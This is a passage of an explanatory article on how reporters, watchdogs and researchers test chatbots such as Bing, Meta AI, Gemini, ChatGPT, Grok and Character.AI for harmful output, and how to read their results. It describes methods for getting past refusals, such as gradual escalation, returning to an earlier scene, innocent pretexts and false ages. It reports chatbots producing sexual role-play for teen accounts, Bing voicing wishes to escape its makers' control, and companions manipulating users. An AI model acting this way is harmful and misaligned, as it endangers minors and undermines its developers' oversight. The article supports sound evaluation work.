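# Testing AI chatbots for harmful output: informal probing and systematic red-teaming

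## What is being tested when someone tests a chatbot for harmful output?

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Well-known chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each run on a large language model, a system that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. Their makers train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a weapon, and many people test whether they reliably refuse. These testers look for harmful output, which is a response that could plausibly harm the user or somebody else.

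Two groups do this testing. Reporters, product reviewers and campaign groups mostly talk to a chatbot as a customer would and steer the conversation as it goes. Developers, government institutes and academics mostly send planned sets of requests and tally the responses. When their results conflict, a useful first check is whether they tested the same thing, because often one group has tested a finished product and the other a bare model.

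### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in its reply. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, and the two steps repeat until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely one.

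The same process produces refusals. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, a tester who sends it once will probably record a refusal, while a tester who sends it ten times, each in a new conversation, has about a 40% chance of getting at least one answer. The two testers can therefore honestly report different results for the same model.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much this matters in practice. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two standard collections to four small open models, 20 times per model, across four temperatures and five random seeds (the starting numbers for the draw). Another language model acted as the judge, the person or program that classifies responses, and labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. Many of these requests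 had only occasional changes, but for 7% to 12% of all requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label.

Some of that instability comes from the judge. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of requests changed label, which Larsen attributes to hardware rounding differences and inconsistent judging. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of requests changed label with one judge and 27% with another. The models tested are also far smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, so the percentages probably don't apply to them.

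The randomness carries over to commercial chatbots, whose answers vary from one try to the next. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put the same questions five times each to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. In the ordinary chat window, two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time. The questions covered knowledge, reasoning, bias and flattery, so the figure doesn't directly measure refusals.

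### The layers of a chatbot product

The model is only one part of the chatbot a customer talks to. The innermost layer of safeguards is the model's trained refusals. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, and the model keeps this tendency wherever a company uses it.

The company also places a text called the system prompt ahead of the user's first message. The user normally never sees this text, which can set the chatbot's name and tone and rule subjects in or out. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes safety tests in which two public-facing chatbots with different purposes gave notably different responses because of their configuration and context.

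Filters are separate programs that check the user's message before the model receives it, or the model's reply before the user does. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), for instance, describes OpenAI's Moderation API as the hate-speech filter for ChatGPT. A filter can block a reply that the model has already written. An outside tester who gets a curt refusal often can't tell which layer of the system it came from.

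Age settings determine which set of rules applies. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI automatically places an account in the teen version if the user states an age between 13 and 17, or if its system estimates that the user is under 18. The teen version has tighter safeguards on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit sexual content.

A mode is a product setting that changes the chatbot's persona, tone or content limits, such as a kids' mode or a "spicy" one. Some products also offer companions, which are persistent characters for friendship, romance or role-play. Fortune (2025) reported that Elon Musk's xAI was among the companies that had already introduced sexually explicit companions. Turning on a mode or companion changes what is being tested, so a report that doesn't mention it is hard to interpret.

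The last layer is memory and account history: custom instructions, facts carried over from earlier chats, and everything earlier in the current conversation. Two people who type the same sentence may therefore send the model quite different inputs. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which identical prompts got different responses when sent from real users' accounts than when sent as bare calls to the model.

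Those bare calls go through an API (application programming interface), which lets a developer's program send text to a model and get text back. A test through the API covers the model's trained refusals and any filters the company applies there. It misses the consumer product's system prompt, age settings, modes, memory and any filters that exist only in the app. It also misses routing, the company's choice of which version of a model serves which customer.

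Researchers use the API anyway because it is cheap and fast and lets them control settings such as temperature. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user too much. Researchers worked mainly through APIs in 96% of those studies.

An API test would give a worst case if the missing layers only ever made a product safer. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) found something like this in *Dual Standards* when they put 100 statements on sensitive subjects to ChatGPT and Gemini, both by API and on the web. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed 18% of each product's web replies as moderated, compared with 13% of ChatGPT's API replies and 9% of Gemini's. The size of the gap is doubtful, because a separate classifier put the moderated share at 82% on the web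 and 58% by API, and human annotators and AI judges who compared the same pairs of replies for moderation agreed little more than they would have by chance.

Other studies found the opposite gap for some models. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a language model played a user with delusional, conspiratorial or pseudo-scientific ideas. GPT-4o's bad behaviour (encouraging the delusion, raising the emotional stakes, flattery, harmful advice) was nearly twice as intense through the API as in ChatGPT, and ChatGPT referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the chat version was worse, by a smaller margin. Klem and Peters found that consumer interfaces were generally more sycophantic than APIs, with DeepSeek as the one large exception. It sided with both parties to the same quarrel in 82.3% of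 cases through the API and 43% in its consumer interface.

So no fixed correction can convert an API result into a result for the product. Rebuilding the product from outside doesn't work well either. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulating system prompts to their API calls, the average gap in scores between the API and the product went from 6.5 percentage points to 6.4. They could not confirm that a company serves exactly the same model on both, so part of the gap may not come from the layers. The API's behaviour can also change over time. Kirgis and colleagues tested one endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had reversed.

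### Harmful, against policy, illegal

When people say a chatbot produced something it shouldn't have, they can mean that the reply was harmful, that it broke the provider's policy, or that it was illegal. If a user in a manic state announces a cosmic mission and the chatbot treats the mission as real, the reply could make that person worse, though it may break no law. OpenAI's rules for under-18s bar romantic language, so a single endearment to a 16-year-old breaks policy, even if the harm is debatable and no court would act on it. Sexual images of children are illegal in many countries, whatever the provider's policy permits.

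One output can fail all three tests. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises an earlier edition of OpenAI's rulebook for its models, which has separate rules for obeying the law and for a complete ban on sexual content involving minors. But outputs fail one test and pass another often enough to distort results. By a keyword count, 112 of Larsen's 876 "harmful" requests concerned copyright. Reproducing a protected text may be unlawful, but it is hardly dangerous in the way that weapon instructions are. The copyright requests were also by far the least stable, with 89% falling short of the 16-in-20 mark, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A failure rate that pools copyright and self-harm requests is therefore difficult to interpret.

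The standard also depends on who is asking. A role-play in which the chatbot plays the user's partner and declares its love may be within the rules for an adult's account, but it is a failure for a 13-year-old's. The rulebook that thezvi summarises allowed even erotica in appropriate contexts, and in October 2025, Fortune reported, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon generate erotica for verified adults. For under-18s, OpenAI lists romantic or sexualized role-play among the higher-risk areas. Under the updated teen rules of August 2026, ChatGPT also should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

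A reader therefore cannot score such a transcript without knowing the age on the account. Testers usually open an account for the purpose, often registering it with a chosen age. Registering as 13 tests the teen rules, while registering as an adult and then writing like a 13-year-old first tests whether the company's age-estimation system identifies the user as a teen. Both tests are reasonable, but a failure in the second may mean only that the teen rules were never applied.

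### Informal probing, scripted persona tests and red-teaming

Most tests of this kind can be sorted by whether the testers fixed the prompts in advance, whether they counted every attempt, and who judged the result and by what rule.

| Kind of test | Prompts fixed in advance? | Every attempt counted? | Who judges, and how? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal probing | No. The tester steers as the conversation goes | Usually not | The tester, often without a written rule |
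| Scripted persona test | Yes. Researchers pose as a defined user, such as a 13-year-old | Usually | The researchers, usually by set categories |
| Systematic red-teaming | The goals are fixed; the wording may adapt | Yes | A person, a classifier or a language model, by a stated criterion |

The Wall Street Journal's tests of Meta AI belong in the first row. Tests in the third row need the most preparation. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes that organisers state what they are evaluating, which vulnerability they are looking for, how they will recognise success, and their threat model, which describes whom the tester imitates, what that person wants and what means they have. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of goals that the attacks achieved.

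Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red-teaming" to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used red for the Soviet Union in its Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency had red teams play the attacker against classified computer systems. People quickly began applying the term to language models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and within a year the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. Security red teams try to break into a system, but *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes that with generative AI the term increasingly covers provoking a model into undesired responses. Practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) also put harmful content near the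 centre of the job. Majumdar and colleagues regard this change as a loss, because red-teaming began as a way to question a whole plan and is now mostly used to find flaws in a single model.

Real studies often combine informal probing with systematic methods. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessments*, which cover products that children and teenagers use, draw on single- and multi-turn exchanges (one message, or several in a row) across a range of topics. The organisation rates each product against eight written principles, though principles as broad as "Put People First" leave much to the rater's judgement. Kirgis and colleagues fixed their 14 opening messages but let the simulated user improvise from there, as an informal tester would. Two research assistants and a language model then graded every reply by a rubric.

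At the systematic end, *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which 20 models each received the same 250 prompts, and software from the company Aymara AI scored all 5,000 responses against written safety policies. The responses came through an API, mostly at default settings. A reporter who tries a chatbot on a phone and keeps no tally has a much worse record of what happened, but has tested the app a teenager would use.

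## How do reporters and reviewers get chatbots to produce sexual or harmful content?

On the evening of 14 February 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, spent two hours talking to the chatbot that Microsoft had just added to its search engine, Bing, and opened to a small group of testers. He told The Ringer (2023) that he had seen screenshots from people testing the chatbot's limits and used them as his starting point. His conversation is probably the best-known early case of informal probing, and later testers have reused much of what he did.

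In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) described an evening's conversation with the chatbot, and the Times published the full transcript of about 10,000 words. He first asked for the chatbot's code name and operating rules, which it declined to give, and then asked what abilities it wished for and what caused it stress. He didn't bring up the "shadow self", Carl Jung's name for the part of the mind that people hide, until his 15th message, when he asked about the chatbot's own. It replied that it might not have one. In his next message, Roose pressed it to imagine one and hold nothing back, and it replied with a long list of wishes to break its rules and escape the Bing team's control. A later question led it to write about deadly viruses and nuclear codes, but a safety filter apparently deleted the answer as soon as it was complete.

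After about an hour, the chatbot began declaring its love for Roose and telling him that his marriage was unhappy. He hadn't asked for this, and when he changed the subject by asking for help choosing a garden rake, it gave him sensible advice and then went back to declaring its love. Roose conceded that he had pushed the chatbot on purpose, and that his questions about dark fantasies might have set the tone for what followed. But other testers had odd experiences too. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* reports that the chatbot compared another technology reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

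Microsoft blamed the length of the conversations, writing in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the product's first week, that users could provoke unhelpful or off-tone replies in sessions of 15 or more questions. It then limited everyone to five turns (one question and one reply each) per session and 50 per day. Only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages, Microsoft said, so the limit would barely affect most people. Under that limit, Roose's conversation would have ended just after he asked to see the rules, ten messages before the shadow self came up. Users wanted longer chats back, and by 8 March the company allowed ten turns per session and 120 per day (Digital Trends, 2023).

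### The methods by type

Later testers have mostly used the eight methods below, none of which requires programming. The right-hand column shows what each method can reveal about the product.

| Method | What the tester does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Registering an age | Opens an account with a chosen birth date, often that of a 13-year-old | Whether the rules for teenagers work |
| Stating an age in the chat | Mentions an age or school year, sometimes on an adult's account | Whether the product reacts to what the user writes |
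| Gradual escalation | Starts with an innocent subject or scene and goes a little further with each message | Whether safeguards take account of where a conversation is heading |
| Returning to an earlier scene | Steers a role-play back to the point before a refusal | Whether a refusal lasts |
| Harmless-sounding reason | Presents the request as study, fiction or help for someone else | Whether an innocent purpose unlocks the same content |
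| User-made character | Builds a persona on the company's platform, or talks to one that another user built | Whether the company's rules cover those characters |
| Extended session | Keeps one conversation going, sometimes for an hour or more | Whether safeguards hold over time |
| Special mode | Switches on a setting, pays for it or earns it through use | Whether each mode keeps to its own limits |

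Testers usually combine several of these methods, so it is hard to tell which one produced the result. Roose's conversation combined an extended session with gradual escalation. A reporter who registers as 13, mentions school and then offers an innocent reason has tested three things in one chat. If the chatbot refuses at first and later gives in, the cause may be the innocent reason, the extra messages or the randomness of the replies.

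PBS reported that researchers got around ChatGPT's refusals simply by giving an innocent purpose or claiming to ask for a friend. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) reports that contractors for Meta used fake teen accounts to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI on high-risk subjects.

### Meta AI and its user-made characters

Reporters at The Wall Street Journal used most of these methods on Meta's chatbots for *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users*, published in April 2025. People familiar with the concerns of Meta staff told the newspaper that employees had warned that the company was not protecting underage users from sexual conversations. Starting in January, the reporters held hundreds of conversations over several months. They talked to Meta AI, the company's own assistant in Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, which sometimes spoke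 in voices Meta had licensed from celebrities. They also talked to characters that users had built with Meta's tools.

Some of the test accounts were registered on Instagram as belonging to 13-year-olds. Meta AI took part in sexual role-play with these accounts, even when the tester began by giving an age and a school grade. It routinely worked the user's age into the story. The conversations tended to begin with an innocent imagined scene, such as a walk on a beach, and quickly turn romantic. If the user responded warmly and wanted to continue, the chatbot moved to explicit material. Sometimes the chatbots escalated without being pushed by the testers.

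Meta AI also often refused or deflected prompts. With underage users, it sometimes tried to change the scene to something tame, such as building a snowman. The reporters could regularly get past these barriers by asking the character to go back to the previous scene. Such a response interrupts the role-play for one message but leaves the earlier story in the conversation, so the user can return to it.

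The user-made characters behaved much the same way. The vast majority of those that Meta had approved and recommended as popular would take part in sexual scenarios with adults, and some of these characters presented themselves as minors. In one exchange that few testers would have thought to plan for, a character that described itself as a high-school student claimed to come from the same city as the reporter and proposed meeting at a real café within six blocks of where he was. The Journal describes other characters using an account's biographical details to steer the chat towards romance.

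Meta's own testers had already found the central problem. One employee wrote in an internal note that there were "multiple red-teaming examples" in which the AI broke its rules within a few prompts, even after the user had said they were 13. The best reason to believe the Journal's result is that people inside the company, with a different purpose and better access, had reached the same conclusion. The two findings aren't fully independent, though. The reporters started testing because they had heard of the staff's concerns, so they knew roughly where to look.

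Some of what the Journal's reporters found resulted from a deliberate decision at Meta. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the company had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that the chatbots were too cautious. Staff warned at the time that this would give underage users access to sexual role-play. Late in 2024, after a long internal campaign, Zuckerberg approved barring users registered as teenagers from user-made characters, but Meta's own assistant stayed open to everyone aged 13 and over. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

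Meta called the tests "manufactured", but it changed the product after the Journal shared its findings. It blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play through Meta AI and sharply limited explicit audio in the celebrities' voices. Some characters that had presented themselves as underage began to describe themselves as "ageless", though not always. In tests after the changes, the reporters found that Meta AI still often allowed romantic role-play when a user stated an underage age in the chat. Meta seems to have fixed the behaviour only for accounts with a teenager's birth date. One sexualised character, whose transcripts the Journal had given Meta in February, was still available two months later.

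### Gemini and ChatGPT with a 13-year-old's account

A reporter for The Atlantic ran a much smaller test of Google's chatbot that spring for her article *Sexting with Gemini* (2025). She opened an account for a fictional 13-year-old, and Google automatically gave her the version of Gemini with protections for teenagers. Gemini refused her first, direct request for sexual talk, but produced some of the material when she presented the request as a harmless-sounding exercise. The next day, a different harmless-sounding task led to sexual role-play, which became violent as she asked for more.

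Google's spokesperson replied that the exchange took "specific techniques and multiple attempts". The reporter said that, apart from the innocent task, she had only sent short, informal messages. Both descriptions fit her account, since the first request failed, as Google implies, but a curious teenager could probably have thought of the rest.

Her article is unusually useful because she tried again after Google had added protections. A couple of weeks later, the chatbot refused both the direct request and the innocent task, on the same account and on a second one that she registered as a 13-year-old's. The refusals indicate that Google had blocked these two approaches, so the original conversation was no longer good evidence about the current product. But two accounts and a few messages can't establish that the teen version was now safe.

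In April 2025, the technology news site TechCrunch tested ChatGPT using several accounts registered to fictional minors, and for a time it could get the chatbot to produce erotic text. In a statement reprinted by Hypertext, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's rules confined erotica to narrow contexts such as scientific, historical or news writing, but "a bug allowed responses outside those guidelines". The company said it was deploying a fix.

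An outside tester with only a transcript cannot check an explanation like that. According to the companies and insiders, the failures at OpenAI, Meta and Google had different causes: a bug in ChatGPT, a deliberate exception at Meta, and a user whose prompts got around Gemini's rules. To the user, each looked like a chatbot writing sexual material for a child's account. The Journal could trace its result to a policy only because it had sources inside Meta. The cause matters because fixing the software does not change a policy that permits the content.

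### Grok's modes, plans and companions

The tests of Gemini and ChatGPT used one kind of account in the ordinary chat window. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has so many settings that reviewers had to plan which combinations to try. For Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026), testing ran from November 2025 to 22 January 2026. Testers used an iPhone app, the Grok website and @grok, an account that replies publicly to users on the social network X. They tried the free plan and the paid SuperGrok plan, and covered text, voice, images, video and companions, with Kids Mode on and off.

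The test accounts represented users aged 13 to 17. In the Grok app, users who gave their true age got the default chat, two children's voice modes (a story time and a trivia game) and one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. Paying subscribers under 18 could also generate images. Those who entered an adult's birth date got everything, including companions designed for erotic role-play. The website didn't ask for an age, so anyone could use the full adult product. Mentioning high school, parents or homework in the chat made no difference. Grok occasionally asked whether the user was 18, but it accepted a yes.

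The testers used accounts with both true and false ages, so readers can tell which safeguard failed in each case. When a 14-year-old reaches an adult companion by entering a false birth date, only the age check has failed. The findings from accounts with true ages were more serious for Kids Mode. With the age set to 14 and Kids Mode on, Grok used language that played down sexual assault and, on request, wrote a demeaning joke about obese people. The image generator also produced sexualised pictures with Kids Mode on.

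The @grok account on X had weaker limits than the app or the website. For example, Grok was more tolerant of well-known conspiracy theories on X than in the app or on the website, where it said more firmly that they were false. If a tester tried only one of the three, their opinion of Grok would have depended on which one they used. Much of the public criticism that January concerned sexualised images of real people that users had made through the X account.

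Companion apps reward continued use. Talking to the companion and doing things it "likes" raises the user's relationship level, while keeping up a "streak" unlocks new clothing for the character. The app also sends notifications that invite the user back, sometimes into a sexual scene. A tester therefore has to keep using the app to reach parts of it that a single question would never reveal. Testers also found that companions acted possessively and compared themselves with the user's real friends, behaviour that testing from a list of forbidden requests would probably miss.

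In long conversations, Good Rudi, the companion meant for teenagers, began to reply in the voices of the adult companions and to produce explicit sexual content. Common Sense Media writes that this happened "eventually", so readers can't tell whether it took 20 messages or several hundred. The change of voice suggests that the app had stopped keeping the characters separate, though an outside tester can't confirm that.

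Common Sense Media stated several limits of its review. The results describe Grok as of 16 January 2026, and its accounts may not have captured every harmful output, given the number of combinations. It also relied on press reports and public documents for the scale of the image scandal. Its testers didn't use sophisticated jailbreaks that most teenagers couldn't use. Jailbreaks are prompts or conversations designed to get a model to give what it would otherwise refuse. This last limit makes the findings more relevant to parents, because an ordinary teenager could use the methods that produced the failures. It also means xAI can't learn from the review how Grok would hold up against a determined attacker.

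Common Sense Media gave Grok its worst rating, "unacceptable", overall and on seven of its eight principles. Robbie Torney, its head of AI assessments, called Grok "among the worst we've seen" in a press release (Common Sense Media, 2026). His team has reviewed many other chatbots, so he can compare them, but readers would need results from the same test on each product to check how much worse Grok is.

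### ChatGPT for Teens and the age of the account

After OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, New York Times reporter Brian X. Chen tested it with homework problems and essay questions for *Why my conversations with ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ made me very worried*. According to the Straits Times' summary of the article, the chatbot still gave direct answers to homework, and it missed some warnings of suicide before responding properly later in the conversation. If the summary is right, a tester who stopped at the first reply would have recorded a worse result than one who continued the conversation.

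Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested the product before and after launch with more than 4,000 prompts. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the product refused explicit sexual role-play. This is a better result than TechCrunch got in 2025, although the tests differed too much for a precise comparison.

The institute also timed some conversations to find out when the product would alert a parent. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), testers posed as teenagers on new accounts linked to a parent's. They received no alerts after talking about self-harm for 15 minutes, then for 30 minutes on another account, and later about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for an hour. Testers did receive four alerts in the broader testing, all from accounts with longer histories, according to Indiana Public Media's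 *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026). Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* adds that those accounts contained weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects.

To explain the missing alerts, OpenAI told Common Sense Media after the tests that a parent's account must be linked to the teenager's for three hours before any alert can arrive. Common Sense Media replied that only some of its accounts were inside that period, and it stood by its findings. But OpenAI claimed in the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) that "the bulk" of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were active. A log of when the testers linked each account and when each conversation began could settle the disagreement.

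If OpenAI is right about most of the accounts, the test is weak evidence of how alerts work for a family that linked its accounts last month. It would still have found a gap in alerts during the first few hours, which parents may not know about. Either way, the dispute shows a weakness in the usual practice of testing with new accounts, because a safeguard that depends on an account's history may behave differently for a real teenager who has used the product for months.

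Testers also tried stating an age in the chat. Business Today reports that, in repeated testing, accounts registered as belonging to adults did not switch to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The result might differ on an account with a long record of teenage use, but Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's age estimation mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time.

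### What informal probing catches, and what it usually leaves out

The main strength of informal probing is that it can test a whole product. By using chatbots as customers would, reporters and reviewers found failures in celebrity voices, notifications, alerts to parents and age checks, all of which a test through the API would have missed.

Informal probing can also catch failures that nobody has thought to list. Planned tests look for specific failures, and in February 2023 hardly anyone would have listed a search engine declaring love for a user and attacking the user's marriage. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That is too strong, because a lab can run two-hour conversations. gHacks' *More Chatting, More Learning* describes a post in which Microsoft acknowledged that its testers' sessions were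 not usually long or intricate. Developers already know about some of the failures that informal probing finds, as Meta's internal notes show.

Published accounts usually leave out the failed attempts. The Journal held hundreds of conversations but describes the results only in words such as "often" and "regularly". A chatbot that refused 95% of the time would still produce about 15 failures in 300 conversations, enough for a long article. The Journal's wording suggests that Meta AI failed far more often than that, but readers can't work out the rate. The reporters could have improvised their prompts and still recorded the outcome of each conversation.

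Full transcripts are also rare, sometimes for good reason. The Journal withheld the explicit parts of its chats, and Common Sense Media chose not to publish the images from its own tests of Grok. Roose's transcript is public, so readers can see that the chatbot talked of breaking rules after he had twice asked about a shadow self, but declared its love without being asked. His column makes the same distinction but quotes only a few lines, so readers could not have checked it without the transcript.

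Few of these articles state a rule for what counts as a failure, either. Readers don't need one when the material is explicit and the account belongs to a 13-year-old, but milder cases are harder to classify. After the Journal's inquiries, Meta made a version of its assistant that refused to go beyond kissing with accounts registered to teenagers. A conversation that stopped at kissing would pass under a rule against sexual acts but fail under a rule against any romantic role-play with a minor.

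## How do watchdog groups turn such conversations into counted results?

Campaign groups can settle a borderline case like that one by writing the rule before they start. They also tend to want a number, which is easier to show a parent or a lawmaker than a transcript. They usually run scripted persona tests, much like the one Meta's contractors ran on rival chatbots.

The researchers invent a child with an age, some interests and a problem, and open a matching account. They write a list of prompts that such a child might send and a rule for what makes a reply harmful. Then they send the prompts, preferably several times each because the replies vary, and label every reply. The result is the share of all replies, including refusals, that they labelled harmful. Counting the refusals is the main improvement on a newspaper article. But the share depends on the prompts the group chose as well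 as on the chatbot.

Few groups follow the full procedure. Some write the child persona in advance but improvise the conversation, and others send the prompts to something other than the product a child would use.

### The same 60 prompts in the app and through the API

*Fake Friend*, published in August 2025 by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), covers both kinds of test. CCDH is a non-profit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation. Its researchers invented three 13-year-olds: one who was depressed and suicidal, one fixated on losing weight, and one who wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. They wrote 20 prompts for each, drawing on earlier research and, for the suicidal persona, on forums where people discuss self-harm.

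In early July 2025, the researchers opened a free ChatGPT account for each persona, gave its age as 13, and spent up to two hours on each list while recording the screen. They followed the script except that they accepted ChatGPT's offers to continue in a direction that might produce new harmful content, and tried an innocent pretext when it refused a prompt. They labelled an answer harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. By that rule, 45 of the 60 prompts produced a harmful answer, and for two of the personas the first came within two minutes.

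The researchers then sent each of the 60 prompts to OpenAI's API 20 times, using the version of the model they thought closest to the one in the app. They labelled the 1,200 responses by hand. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped resolve disagreements. They judged 638 (53%) of the responses harmful. The share was 66% for eating disorders, 50% for substance abuse and 44% for suicide and self-harm.

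The headline figure of 53% is easy to misread. It comes entirely from the API, where no account was registered to a 13-year-old. Except where a prompt mentioned an age, nothing indicated to the model that the user was a child. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often ChatGPT gave harmful answers to teenagers' accounts. CCDH states plainly that these prompts went to the API, but one of its headings gives the result as "53% of prompts", which is a different quantity.

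Of the 60 prompts, 36 (60%) produced at least one harmful response through the API, and the other 24 produced none in 20 tries each. All 638 harmful responses therefore came from the 720 replies to those 36 prompts, an average failure rate of 89%. Most prompts seem to have drawn much the same kind of response every time, so the overall rate of 53% doesn't mean that any given prompt had a roughly even chance of a harmful answer.

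The headline figure therefore depends heavily on the choice of prompts. If CCDH had replaced ten typical prompts from the group that failed with ten more like those that never failed, the figure would have dropped from 53% to about 38% with no change in the model. The 1,200 responses also carry much less information than responses to 1,200 separate questions would, and any confidence interval for the figure has to allow for this.

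The API failed on fewer prompts than the app, 36 against 45, even though it had 20 chances to fail on each one. CCDH suspects that the app's system prompt or some other setting makes the model more compliant. That could be right, but the researchers also behaved differently in the app, where they offered pretexts after refusals and sent each prompt in the middle of a long conversation about the same subject. The API runs had no such follow-ups. Sending each prompt once in a fresh app chat, with no follow-up, would have separated the effect of the product from that of the tester.

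CCDH's rule for harm is also broad. Its 60 prompts range from questions a school nurse might well answer to requests for lethal methods, and a harmful answer to any of them adds one to the total. A response could count as harmful even if it included a warning. CCDH published all the prompts, so readers can judge them for themselves, but a breakdown by severity would be more useful than the single percentage.

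The researchers also noted that 297 of the 638 harmful responses (47%) included an offer to continue, sometimes on the harmful subject itself. One such offer in a transcript might be a fluke, but the count shows that the model makes them often.

CCDH judged 41% of responses to eating-disorder prompts harmful in 2023 and 66% in 2025. It takes the later figure as a sign that ChatGPT had not improved, but that follows only if it tested the same products with the same prompts and judged harm by the same rule in both years.

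When they tested ChatGPT, the researchers found no effective parental controls. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), so the app results predate at least that change.

### What a count per hour measures

CCDH could calculate a percentage because it knew how many responses it had. The campaign group ParentsTogether Action, working with the child-safety group Heat Initiative, instead measured how often harmful interactions occurred over time. For *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adult researchers posed as five children aged 12 to 15 on Character.AI, a platform where users create characters for others to talk to. In about 50 hours of conversation with 50 characters, they logged 669 harmful interactions, or about one every five minutes.

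| Category | Harmful interactions |
|---|---:|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

The researchers gave each child a written profile, based on documented cases, profiles of real children and advice from parents and online-safety experts. They picked ten characters that might appeal to each child, all with at least 5,000 earlier interactions. They improvised the conversations, so the study is closer to informal probing than *Fake Friend* is. Both the researchers and the characters raised sensitive subjects.

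The researchers talked to each character for 15 minutes and gave the child's age within the first five, so Character.AI had two signals of age, from the account and from the chat. They then dropped the characters that mostly gave perfunctory replies. They kept the 26 that offered ideas of their own and showed curiosity about the user, and held further conversations with them of 30 to 60 minutes each.

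In this study, a harmful interaction is one reply that contains harmful content, whatever its length. A tester who leaves a role-play after the first sexual reply therefore logs one interaction, while a tester who stays for half an hour might log thirty from the same scene. The hourly rate also goes up if the tester types quickly or the character writes short replies, though neither has anything to do with how safe the platform is.

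ParentsTogether Action didn't give the total number of replies, but it published its full transcripts, so anyone could count the replies and work out what share were harmful. A second group of readers could also check the labels. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, helped the researchers with the categories, but their methodology doesn't mention a second person labelling the same replies.

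Dropping the duller characters made sense for a group looking for harm, and children presumably drop them too. But it meant that most of the 50 hours went to the characters most willing to lead a conversation. A first conversation with each of the 50 characters and one long conversation with each of the 26 would take at most 38.5 hours, so some characters must have had more than one long conversation. A few very bad characters given extra time could account for a large part of the 669.

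The personas also affected the split between categories. One of the five children was curious about romance, and another felt ready for a girlfriend. Grooming and sexual exploitation might still have been the largest category if none of the children had shown such interests, but the study can't show that. It does clearly show that adult characters took part in romantic and sexual role-play after the user had given a child's age, which is a failure regardless of the hourly rate.

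So the rate of one every five minutes is mainly useful for comparison with repeats of the same test. If ParentsTogether Action ran the same personas on the same characters for the same time after Character.AI had changed its safeguards, a large drop would suggest that the changes had helped. Running the same protocol on a rival platform would also give a fair comparison if the testers picked the characters in the same way. The rate can't be compared with CCDH's 53%, which has a different unit, or multiplied by the hours that real children spend on Character.AI to estimate their exposure to harm.

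Four of the personas had accounts registered at their stated age. The youngest said she was 12 but used an account registered to a 13-year-old, because Character.AI doesn't accept younger users. Her conversations therefore also tested whether the platform reacts when a user admits to being below the minimum age.

Character.AI's filter blocked some messages in sexual scenes, but the role-play continued afterwards, as it did in The Wall Street Journal's tests of Meta AI. A study that counted only explicit messages would have recorded the filter as working and missed the rest of the conversation.

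Character.AI told the Washington Post that users had created two of the celebrity characters in the report and that it had removed them. Removing them does little on a platform with some 18 million characters. When the researchers published their own character, it went live immediately, with no sign of a safety review.

### One script for ten chatbots

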